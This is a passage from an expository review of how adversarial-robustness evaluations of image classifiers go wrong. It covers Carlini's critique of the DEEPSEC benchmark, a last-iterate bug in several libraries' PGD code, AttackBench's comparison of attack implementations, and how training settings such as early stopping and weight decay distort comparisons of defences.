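Carlini examined DEEPSEC's implementation of the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which generates its training examples with PGD. In DEEPSEC, this defence performed worse than a simpler form of adversarial training, the reverse of what earlier work had found. In February 2019, Carlini opened several discussion threads on the project's GitHub page. One of them, *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019), listed three departures from the original method.

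- The original trains only on adversarial examples, but DEEPSEC's version trained on a mixture of adversarial and unaltered images.
- Mądry and colleagues had found that a robust network must be much larger than one that only has to classify unaltered images. DEEPSEC used a small network.
- The original MNIST network trained for 83 epochs, or passes through the training data. DEEPSEC's trained for 20.

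Ling and colleagues replied that they had "carelessly mixed" the two kinds of image and would correct the code, but they didn't think the mistake had weakened the defence. An unaltered image is within the perturbation budget, so in their view adding it to the training set was at worst useless.

This argument does not account for the purpose of the loss. Adversarial training searches the budget for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network to withstand it. The unaltered image is within the budget but is rarely the worst case. If unaltered images have their own term in the loss, the network can lower the total by doing better on them and worse on altered ones. Aleksander Mądry wrote in the same thread that his group had found mixed training produced less robust models overall. Engstrom and colleagues had raised a similar concern about ALP.

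Ling and colleagues chose the small network and short training deliberately. They had given every defence the same architecture, number of epochs and other training settings as the undefended network, because they thought it unfair to compare defences built on different networks. They accepted that a second set of experiments with a larger network would be better for comparing methods that retrain the model.

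Using equal settings has some merit. A user with limited computing power would want to know if a defence works only on a network several times larger, and some of the benefit might come from the network's size. Mądry agreed that fixing the architecture and the number of steps could make a comparison fair. But he added that the other settings, including PGD's own, must then be retuned, because values chosen for a large network and long training may work badly for a small network and short training. Equal settings can favour the method that needs the least training.

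Carlini answered that such an experiment shouldn't carry the name of the original defence. Mądry and colleagues had listed the need for a larger network as one of their paper's three contributions, so a version with a smaller network leaves out part of the method. Carlini also had a practical worry, because he spent much of his time reproducing other people's defences, and every careless reproduction gave inventors an excuse to dismiss the next one.

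By the strict definition, this was a weak defence implementation, at least with respect to the mixed loss. Its effect on the ranking is less clear, because Carlini wrote only that the implementation differences were "possibly" the reason and gave no figure for a corrected version. The ranking also relied on attacks computed for another network and averaged over several kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, Ling and colleagues tested ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, although Mądry and colleagues had designed their defence for 0.031. Any of these choices could have lowered a defence's rank even if the training code had been perfect.

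### Images made to fool a different network

DEEPSEC's defence results all come from transfer attacks. DEEPSEC ran the attacks on the undefended network in step 2, then tested the defended networks only on the saved images. Carlini (2019), in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, compared this with testing old malware on a computer that stores the bytes of a number in a new order. All existing malware would fail, but the computer would be no more secure, because an attacker could rewrite the malware for the new order.

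Ling and colleagues replied that readers should have known about the non-adaptive setting, because they had stated it at the start of the paper's second section. They also argued that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a particular one is the best possible. Finally, they said that anyone who wanted to attack the defended networks directly could, in most cases, load the defended model's file in place of the undefended one.

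Attacker skill is a real difficulty for benchmarks. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the results partly measure the expert's effort. Using a fixed set of saved images treats every defence alike and makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same images may be nearly useless against one defence and effective against another.

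The point that no attack is provably the best is weaker. Every attack, adaptive or not, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An adaptive attack that lowers measured accuracy from 60% to 20% brings that bound closer to the true value, even if a better attack would lower it to 5%. The lack of a provably best attack is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the 60% figure than the 20% figure.

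The reply by Ling and colleagues also left out an intermediate option, which is to run standard PGD unchanged on the defended network, using that network's own gradients. This requires no special skill and is still non-adaptive, but the attacker has white-box access to the model under test. Carlini argued that "non-adaptive and white-box" means at least this. DEEPSEC's attacker knew the undefended network fully but had no access to the defended one, and could not even send it an image and see the output. If swapping a model file was enough to run the direct attack, as Ling and colleagues wrote, they could have run it for most of their defences.

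A direct attack with unmodified code would not have properly tested every defence. Many of the defences have no usable derivative or mask their gradients, and Carlini acknowledged that adapting the attacks to them would take a lot of work. Transferred images can work better than a direct attack on such defences, as they did against distillation, but Carlini and Wagner had pushed those images well past the point at which the undefended network first made a mistake. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the undefended network produces images that a slightly different network may well classify correctly.

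DEEPSEC declared its setting, which answers the charge that it hid its design, but that setting doesn't support its general conclusions. In March 2019 Carlini offered to set aside the dispute about what a security evaluation should be, and asked for the limitation to be stated in the abstract, the introduction and every broad claim. For example, "capability of defending against some adversarial attacks" would refer to transfer-only attacks instead. DEEPSEC's own conference was still two months away, but he reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

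The choice of setting also cannot explain the low success rates of FGSM and JSMA, because those attacks ran directly on an undefended network to which the attacker had full access by any definition.

### Averaging over attacks

DEEPSEC summarised each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it marked the simpler form of adversarial training as the best. But an attacker can choose which attack to use. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth, while another keeps 60% against all ten. The first has the higher average, 81% compared with 60%, but anyone who knows of the tenth attack can defeat it every time.

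Ling and colleagues replied, in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), that security is often relative in practice. For example, people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although a determined attacker can break into both. Ling and colleagues wanted to capture such overall differences. They also pointed out that the defence of Mądry and colleagues fails too when the attacker is allowed to exceed the budget it was trained for.

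Carlini agreed that no defence is perfect and that some are better than others, but worst-case accuracy already measures such differences. Neither the defence of Mądry and colleagues nor PixelDefend is fully secure, but on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, the first kept about 45% accuracy against the best known attacks and the second kept 9%.

DEEPSEC did not weight its average by how often people meet each attack. An average weighted that way could still be useful, which seems to be the idea behind the Windows comparison. Carlini calculated that DEEPSEC's average was equivalent to facing an attacker who picks a type of budget at random (an ℓ∞ limit 50% of the time, a limit on Euclidean distance 45% and a limit on the number of changed pixels 5%) and then picks a random attack of that type. Adding a few more weak attacks to the platform would have made every defence look more secure.

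Some of the budgets were also too large for any defence to withstand. With ε = 0.6, as in one of DEEPSEC's MNIST tests, an attacker can set every pixel to any value from 0.4 to 0.6, whatever the original image. That is enough to turn the image solid grey or to draw a faint copy of a different digit. A network that reports the new digit may be classifying the image correctly, even though the test counts its answer as wrong.

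### Success rates over 134 images and over 1,000

The table of defence results could also mislead readers. Ling and colleagues attacked 1,000 images but kept only those that fooled the undefended network, so the number of images behind each figure depended on how well the attack had worked in step 2.

In *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly*, Carlini (2019) showed the consequences with two related attacks on CIFAR-10. The least-likely-class attack (LLC) takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Its iterative version (ILLC) takes many small steps and is much stronger. Yet the defended networks averaged 39.4% accuracy under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC, which made LLC appear stronger, both on average and against every defence but one.

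LLC had fooled the undefended network on only 134 of the 1,000 images, and ILLC on all of them. The figures for PGD adversarial training can be turned back into counts:

| Attack | Images kept | Share that fooled the defended network | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 | 38.8% | 52 |
| ILLC | 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 |

So ILLC fooled the defended network on about three times as many images as LLC did, although its percentage is less than half of LLC's. The counts aren't properly comparable either, because nobody reported how the defended network classified the 866 images on which LLC had failed.

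Ling and colleagues answered that the table was meant to show how well each defence handles successful adversarial examples, and that subtracting its figures from 100% doesn't give an attack's success rate. An earlier table, with every attack run on the same undefended network, clearly showed that ILLC was stronger. Carlini accepted this reading but said he was concerned about readers who would miss it, since this was the only table of attacks against defended networks. The reply seems to explain adequately what each figure means. Comparing two defences under the same attack is legitimate, because both face the same images. The percentages mislead only when different attacks are considered together, as they are in DEEPSEC's averages.

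The selection also changes the effect of weak attack code. A missed adversarial example normally raises measured accuracy, but here the image drops out of the calculation. If the remaining images are the easiest to break, the defence could look worse than it would under a better attack. Faulty code in DEEPSEC may therefore have distorted the defence figures in either direction, and readers can't calculate the size of the error from the success rates in the earlier table.

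The selection may also explain why, in one of DEEPSEC's tests on MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than one with a budget of 0.2. A competent attack should never do worse with a larger budget, since it can still make any change the smaller budget allows. But a larger budget can add harder images to the set on which the defence is scored, and a transferred image that has been changed more won't necessarily fool another network more easily.

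### What became of the code

Carlini presented the critique as a poster at the conference where DEEPSEC appeared. He advised readers to treat its main tables of defence results only as measurements of transfer, and to avoid the platform until somebody had confirmed that the remaining attacks and defences were correct. He had examined four of the 16 attacks and one of the 13 defences. All five were faulty, which suggests that others may be faulty too, though he may have started with the ones that looked most suspicious.

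Ling and colleagues later restructured all the code to make it easier to read and adapt, according to the project's page, which gives no corrected results. When ecosyste.ms last updated its catalogue entry for the *DEEPSEC* repository, in 2024, the code had not changed since 21 May 2019 and 15 issues remained open.

Reimplementing an attack from its description can expose errors in the original, but only if somebody compares the two versions. Carlini called such reimplementation extremely valuable. CleverHans already had open-source code for all five methods he examined, and running its JSMA on DEEPSEC's network would have revealed the gap between 76% and 95% before publication. But agreement between two implementations is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can contain the same mistake, as Pintor and colleagues later found in the PGD code of four libraries.

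## The same attack in six software libraries

The developers of CleverHans hoped to make robustness figures comparable by giving everyone the same attack code. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) say that researchers who publish a robustness figure should state the library's version number, the attack and all its settings. They also say that researchers comparing a new figure with an old one should use the library version that produced the old one.

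In CleverHans, a bug fix that changes any benchmark result raises the first part of the version number (the 2 in 2.1.0), although bug fixes usually raise only the last part. Two benchmark results are therefore comparable only if they come from versions that begin with the same number.

These are good rules for making figures comparable, but Papernot and colleagues also wrote that researchers who used the library could "be assured" that high accuracy meant a robust model. That would be true only if the attacks had a find rate q close to 1 on every model, and sharing code doesn't raise q. Users also still choose the settings, and PGD in CleverHans takes ten steps by default, which is often too few.

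The technical report could also mislead anyone who works from its text instead of the code. Its formula for FGSM leaves out the sign function, so a programmer who copied it would usually change the image far too little. When Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defence whose inventors had left the sign out of their own PGD, restoring it and doubling the steps to 100 cut measured accuracy from 77% to 1%. The report also describes an older form of adversarial training, which averages the loss on altered and unaltered images, the mixture that Carlini criticised in DEEPSEC.

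CleverHans was briefly the only standard set of reference implementations. *Foolbox* (2017) offered a second, and researchers can now also choose ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox), Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib.

### An adversarial example found and thrown away

Pintor and colleagues found the same fault in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. The code returned the last point on the attack's path, even if the model had misclassified an earlier one.

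To illustrate the effect, suppose a one-pixel image has a brightness of 0.50 and the budget allows anything from 0.40 to 0.60. The model misclassifies the image only at brightnesses between 0.57 and 0.59, and the loss peaks at 0.575. PGD starts from the unaltered image and takes five steps of 0.02.

| Steps taken | Brightness | Model's answer | Change that would raise the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
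| 0 | 0.50 | right | brighter |
| 1 | 0.52 | right | brighter |
| 2 | 0.54 | right | brighter |
| 3 | 0.56 | right | brighter |
| 4 | 0.58 | wrong | darker |
| 5 | 0.56 | right | not computed |

The fourth step finds an adversarial example but lands slightly past the peak, so the gradient moves the fifth step back to 0.56. The code returns 0.56, and the evaluation counts the model as robust on this image. A sixth step would succeed again and a seventh would fail. This fault can therefore make a longer attack do worse than a shorter one, which should never happen.

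The fix is to keep a copy of the best point so far and return it. This adds almost no computation, because PGD already runs the model on every point except the last to compute the gradient. Pintor and colleagues suggested wrapping the attack in a function that does this, so that users don't have to edit the library.

How much the fault matters depends on the defence. In tests on 100 images each, it affected no images on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. It affected 23% on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and so has a very uneven loss. On a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it, it affected 33%. Comparing defences with the same faulty code therefore favours those with noisy gradients, which often have the least real robustness.

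If the 23% is a share of all 100 images, the fix alone would have cut the measured accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 67% to 44%. Further fixes, including more steps and averaged gradients, brought it to 9%. The same subtraction doesn't work for the random defence, because the share to be subtracted is larger than its measured accuracy of 32%. One possible reason is that a random defence can classify the same image differently each time.

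Randomness also complicates the fix. If a random defence misclassifies an unaltered image 5% of the time, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 50 tries. Code that saved the first point to fool the model would then report an adversarial example that succeeded mostly by chance. A careful evaluator therefore runs the model several more times on the point the attack returns.

The PGD code in the current Torchattacks documentation still has the fault. It overwrites the image on each pass through the loop and returns the last one without checking the model's prediction. The PGD code on the CleverHans website, which is from an older version of the library, does the same. Foolbox once had an option, described on its *Gradient-based attacks* page, that stopped a run as soon as it found an adversarial example, so that the last point was also a successful one. The finding by Pintor and colleagues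 covers ART and Foolbox only in the versions they examined, so users of later releases would need to check the end of the loop themselves.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of about twenty attacks, taken from the six libraries and from code released by the attacks' inventors. It tested all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. One network in each group was undefended. The paper reports 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650 (102 × 5 + 35 × 4).

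Nearly every implementation ran with its default settings and a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the model's output and a backward pass computes a gradient. Each step of PGD uses one of each, so the limit allows 1,000 steps. After an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the program can finish but makes no further progress.

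AttackBench also saves the best adversarial example from the run, so its scores aren't affected if a library returns the last point instead of the best one. Any gap between libraries must therefore have another cause. Someone who used the libraries directly could encounter both problems.

AttackBench looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, but PGD and many other attacks need a fixed limit on the size of the change. The benchmark therefore runs these attacks up to ten times per image. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a lower and an upper bound, then narrows the gap between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 steps.

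The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best results of all the implementations combined:

optimality = (A · ε₀ − S) / (A · ε₀ − S*)

A is the network's accuracy on unaltered images. S is the area under the curve of measured accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀. S* is the same area for a hypothetical combined attack that uses, for each image, the smallest successful change any implementation found. ε₀ is the budget at which this combined attack leaves no image correctly classified. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at A for every budget, so S = A · ε₀ and the score is 0%. An attack that matches the combined one scores 100%.

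The formula is equivalent to giving an attack credit for each correctly classified image it breaks. If the attack changes the image by d, it gets a credit of ε₀ − d, or zero if d is larger than ε₀. Its score is its total credit divided by the combined attack's total. For example, if the smallest known changes for three images are 2, 4 and 10, then ε₀ = 10 and the combined attack's total credit is 8 + 6 + 0 = 14. An attack that needs changes of 5 and 8 for the first two images and fails on the third gets 5 + 2 + 0 = 7, so its score is 50%.

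An attack's final score is its average over the networks. It can't be converted into an error in measured robust accuracy at a particular budget, because it covers every budget from 0 to ε₀. It also compares an attack only with other known attacks, which may all have missed some adversarial examples.

### Five restarts, or a different attack

The largest gap that Cinà and colleagues discussed was for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They measured changes to CIFAR-10 images by the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. As noted earlier, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored 26%.

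They inspected the code and found that ART ran the attack from five starting points by default, while the original used one. A failed run can then take five times as many passes. Two such runs could use up the whole allowance and end the search before it tried smaller budgets.

This gap is partly a product of AttackBench's limit on passes. Without that limit, five starts make an attack stronger. A researcher who wants to test one fixed perturbation budget, and has time for a long run, would be better off with ART's default.

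The restarts are also unlikely to explain the whole gap. The next table gives APGD's average scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks. ART's ℓ2 average is calculated from its scores on the individual networks.

| Distance | Original code | ART |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of the changes) | 90.9% | 25.6% |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | 97.5% | 77.5% |

If ART's default of five starts applied in every row, it can't explain why one row shows a loss of 65 points and the others only about 20. On the undefended network, ART's APGD scored 12% for ℓ1 and 95.8% for ℓ2. It used about 1,500 passes per image in the ℓ1 test, so the limit can't have stopped it on every image.

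A more likely reason for much of the difference is that the first row compares two different algorithms. The original code is APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed for the ℓ1 distance, while ART appears to have used the general attack. When Cinà and colleagues summarised the comparison in 2025, they attributed the 90.9% to AdvLib, but AdvLib's own APGD averaged about 81% on the same five networks.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) gives better evidence that implementations differ, because it looks for the smallest successful change directly and AttackBench doesn't have to search over budgets. Under ℓ1, Foolbox's version and the original had the same score on all five networks, to the nearest percentage point. Under ℓ2, Foolbox's version averaged 54% and the original 89%. A coding fault or a poor default setting could explain this gap, but the budget search can't.

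### When the original code does worse

A library's version of an attack can outperform the code released by the attack's inventors. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% for ℓ2 and 97% for ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss, whereas AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which works directly on the logits.

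The choice of loss can make that much difference. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with both losses on the same defences. On a network with defensive distillation, measured accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. On a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples, it was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. Whichever of the two losses a library uses by default, its attack will therefore fail badly on some defences.

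Even so, the loss may not fully explain the ImageNet gap. The two implementations used the same two losses on CIFAR-10, where their average ℓ∞ scores were close, at 97.5% for the original and about 96% for AdvLib. The version that Cinà and colleagues published at AAAI 2025 is also inconsistent. Its main table groups the original with AdvLib as performing similarly for ℓ2 on ImageNet, with a score of 95.9%, but the text reports only 36.2% for the original. The size of the gap is uncertain until somebody reruns the original code.

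### PGD gives different rankings on different networks

The scores for ordinary PGD under ℓ∞ show how hard it is to name the best library. The averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

| CIFAR-10 network | AdvLib | Foolbox | Torchattacks | DeepRobust | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.9% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 77.4% |
| Certified defence | 94.2% | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% |
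| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 81.9% | 76.0% | 80.9% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 95.9% | 94.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Average | 93.2% | 91.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 88.2% |

ART has the lowest score on the undefended network and the highest on two of the defended ones. The averages differ by only five points, so most of these versions of PGD seem about equally good overall. But a researcher normally tests one defence with one library, and the choice of library can matter much more for a single defence than for the average.

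Default step sizes may explain some of the differences. Torchattacks takes steps of 2/255 whatever the budget, and an undefended network often fails at budgets smaller than that. At those budgets, each step jumps to the edge of the budget, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. The older CleverHans code stops with an error if the step is larger than the budget, but Torchattacks has no such check.

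FGSM has almost no settings to get wrong. Under ℓ∞, the five libraries that offered it produced identical scores on every CIFAR-10 network. For this attack, shared code has made results comparable, which was the aim of CleverHans.

### Batches and crashes

Processing images in batches saves time but can stop an attack from working. With batches of 128 images, the Torchattacks version of APGD made a single forward pass and computed no gradient. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, presumably from images that the network already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues gave it one image at a time, its success rate rose to 98.5%, matching the original code.

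Under the published formula, an attack that changes nothing should score 0, but the failed ℓ∞ run scores 66% in the table for the undefended network. Scores for implementations that fail on most images are therefore unreliable. The APGD and FMN comparisons above are less affected because those attacks eventually succeeded for nearly every image on most of the networks.

Cinà and colleagues counted five programming errors, and described three that make an attack crash:

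- The original code for the BB attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, crashes if any image in the batch is still correctly classified at the start.
- The Torchattacks version of DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary, crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's FMN can crash during projection when it limits the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 distance).

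Crashes rarely lead to a false claim of robustness, because the user can see that the attack did not finish. But an attack that silently returns the wrong point or stops after one pass still produces an accuracy figure that looks normal.

In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues advised users to audit an attack's implementation before relying on it. AttackBench, which they now offer as an installable package in an early test version, can help by letting users run several libraries' versions of an attack on the same model and compare the results. Pixel values are always on a scale from 0 to 1. The package still lists DeepRobust's DeepFool as not working, and it can run DeepRobust only under Python 3.9 because that library depends on an old version of other software.

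## Adversarial training: one defence with many trained versions

Two researchers who test the same attack against "adversarial training" may be attacking very different networks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a much larger network that kept 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand. If the inventor of an attack copies the defence badly, or chooses an old and weak version of it, the attack will have a high success rate mainly because the target is weak. Using a weak version as the baseline can also make a rival defence look better.

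### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes δ, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The attack (the inner maximum) searches for the change that raises the loss L most, and training (the outer minimum) searches for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, training repeats three steps.

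1. Take a batch of images and run PGD on them against the current network.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights.
3. Update the weights and move on to the next batch.

Step 2 ignores the fact that a change in the weights would also change which alteration is worst. A result called Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for the networks in question, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily anyway. The formula also leaves open several choices that anyone who re-implements the method must make:

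- The training attack. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, which makes each update about eight times as expensive as in ordinary training. FGSM is cheaper, but at large budgets their FGSM-trained networks overfitted to its narrow range of adversarial examples and had no robustness to PGD.
- The size of the network. When they trained very small networks with PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same class.
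- Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero during training.
- The mode of batch normalisation. Batch-normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. In training mode they take these from the current batch and update a running average, while in evaluation mode they use the stored average. The attack in step 1 can use either mode.
- When to stop training.

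DEEPSEC's version used a smaller network and shorter training than the original. Two of the last three choices can change robust accuracy by more than the gains reported for many new defences, though all three look more like routine details.

### Robustness lost late in training

Ordinary image classifiers seldom get worse with more training, so researchers usually train them for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training adversarially for this long makes networks less robust. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack throughout training. Accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200, and then declined. Robustness on the training images kept improving, so the network was overfitting.

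The table gives accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, converted from the reported error rates. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Budget | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

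This decline had distorted comparisons between defences. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trades accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, was reported to reach 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally considered a large advance over the original method. But its code stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran the code to the end, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped the original method early, using the same architecture and test attack as the TRADES paper, it reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent improvements to adversarial training. One exception was adding unlabelled training images, which improved robustness further when combined with early stopping.

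Using test accuracy to decide when to stop training leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images instead. On a smaller network this gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best stopping point on the test set, so the leak accounts for very little of the gain from stopping early.

The choice of stopping point can still decide whether a new defence looks like an advance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a method called BETA-AT that does not overfit in this way. It performs about as well as older methods when each network is taken from its best point in training, and significantly better when each is taken from the end. The thesis reports both comparisons. Reporting only the second would have been accurate, but it would have hidden how little the method gains when training is stopped early. Robust accuracy still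 declines late in training with newer training algorithms, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) recommends stopping when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks.

### Small differences in weight decay

Early stopping did not explain the whole difference, because the network that Rice and colleagues trained was more robust than the original even at the end of training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the reason by tabulating the settings used in 21 earlier papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batches held from 32 to 256 images. Nine papers set weight decay to 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four to 1 × 10⁻⁴.

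Pang and colleagues then trained the same large network with each of these three values and stopped each run at its best point.

| Weight decay | No attack | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Accuracy on unaltered images varied by less than 0.3 points, while accuracy under AutoAttack varied by almost six. Someone who checks a copy of the defence only on unaltered images would therefore miss the difference. Across six architectures, running the training attack with batch normalisation in evaluation mode raised accuracy on unaltered images by 0.9 to 1.9 points but changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

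Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, which was originally trained with a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The next table combines two sets of their results for the same architecture, budget and batch-normalisation mode, all measured with AutoAttack.

| Weight decay | Original method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. Its lead grows to 5.1 points if only TRADES uses the better value, 5 × 10⁻⁴, and it trails by 1.3 points if only the original method does. The table has no error bars, so a lead of one or two points may be partly chance. The results still suggest that Rice and colleagues put TRADES at a slight disadvantage, because they used 5 × 10⁻⁴ for their own networks and compared them with a TRADES network trained at 2 × 10⁻⁴. Early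 stopping closed most of the gap, but the better weight decay probably helped.

These results come from CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues cautioned that their recommended settings might not suit other data. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, reports cases in which rival methods failed at every setting tried. Some of the resulting networks always predicted the most common class. SORA's developers stood to benefit from these failures, but they tried settings beyond the published defaults, which many comparisons do not do.

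*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES runs with identical settings could differ greatly in robustness when only the random seed changed. In some runs, the network had learned to mask its gradients, so its accuracy was far higher under 10-step PGD than under AutoAttack. A researcher who trains only one copy may get one of these runs by chance.

### An advantage that belongs to the target

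The differences caused by weight decay are large enough to make a worse attack look better. Suppose an older attack finds 90% of the adversarial examples that exist (q = 0.90), and its inventors tested it on the network trained with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. A new attack finds only 85% (q = 0.85), but its inventor tests it on a new copy of the defence trained at 1 × 10⁻⁴. The attack success rate on correctly classified images is q(A − R)/A, where A is accuracy without an attack and R is the true robust accuracy. For simplicity, take R to be accuracy under AutoAttack, and assume each attack has the same q on both networks.

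| | Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.07% | 85.87% |
| R | 52.19% | 46.43% |
| Success of the older attack | 35.4% | 41.3% |
| Success of the new attack | 33.5% | 39.0% |

The new attack's inventor compares 39.0% with the published 35.4% and reports an improvement of 3.6 points, but on either network the new attack does about two points worse than the old one. Any attack with a find rate above 77% would appear to beat the old attack in this comparison. The two networks' accuracy on unaltered images differs by only 0.2 points, so a reader would have little reason to suspect that the reported improvement comes from the choice of network.

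Running both attacks on the same copy would rank them correctly, even if the copy were poor. The claim about the defence would still be wrong, because 39.0% overstates how easily the attack breaks a well-trained network. The ranking could also change if the find rates differed between networks, as they did for the library versions of PGD.

### Unfair baselines in attack papers

Recent evidence of unfair comparisons concerns the choice of target more than faulty reimplementations. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 black-box attacks, which work without access to the target's weights. The developers of such attacks had mostly tested them on undefended or weakly defended networks. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, 11 of the 13 succeeded more than 40% of the time against an undefended network, but none reached 17% against an adversarially trained network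 of the same architecture. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence published in 2020.

Part of that collapse occurs because most of these attacks computed their adversarial examples on undefended surrogates, which are networks the attacker controls. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained surrogates, the success rate of an attack called BASES against one of the most robust networks rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) estimated that letting attackers choose their surrogate freely would multiply the expected loss of accuracy by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. The usual experiments therefore probably made the attacks look too strong against undefended targets and too weak against defended ones.

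Attack papers can also make progress look faster than it is by comparing new attacks with weak ones. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 100 transfer attacks under common settings. One simple baseline, which averages the predictions of several surrogates, had an average success rate of 66.8% over 13 networks. Five of seven later attacks that also use several surrogates scored lower, between 43.9% and 66.2%. The smallest of these gaps may mean little, and the copies that Wang and colleagues used could be weaker than the originals. But the largest gap, more than 20 points, is hard to attribute to chance.

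Security research on processors has a similar problem. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) reviewed papers on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as a chip's timing, and judged that 67.3% of the papers compared their results unfairly with other work.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that the standards are lopsided, because an attack can count as a success by breaking one version of one model, while a defence has to hold up across many models and attackers. Breaking one version is enough to prove that adversarial examples exist, but not that an attack is stronger than earlier ones, and the quality of the target matters for that second claim.

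### Checking the copy or avoiding it

The easiest precaution is to run the original paper's attack on the copy of a defence and compare the result with the published figure. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which attacks vision models through camouflage hidden in three-dimensional scenes, does this for its copies of several defences. However, it argues that one copy is "no stronger than the original", when an attacker needs to show that the copy is no weaker.

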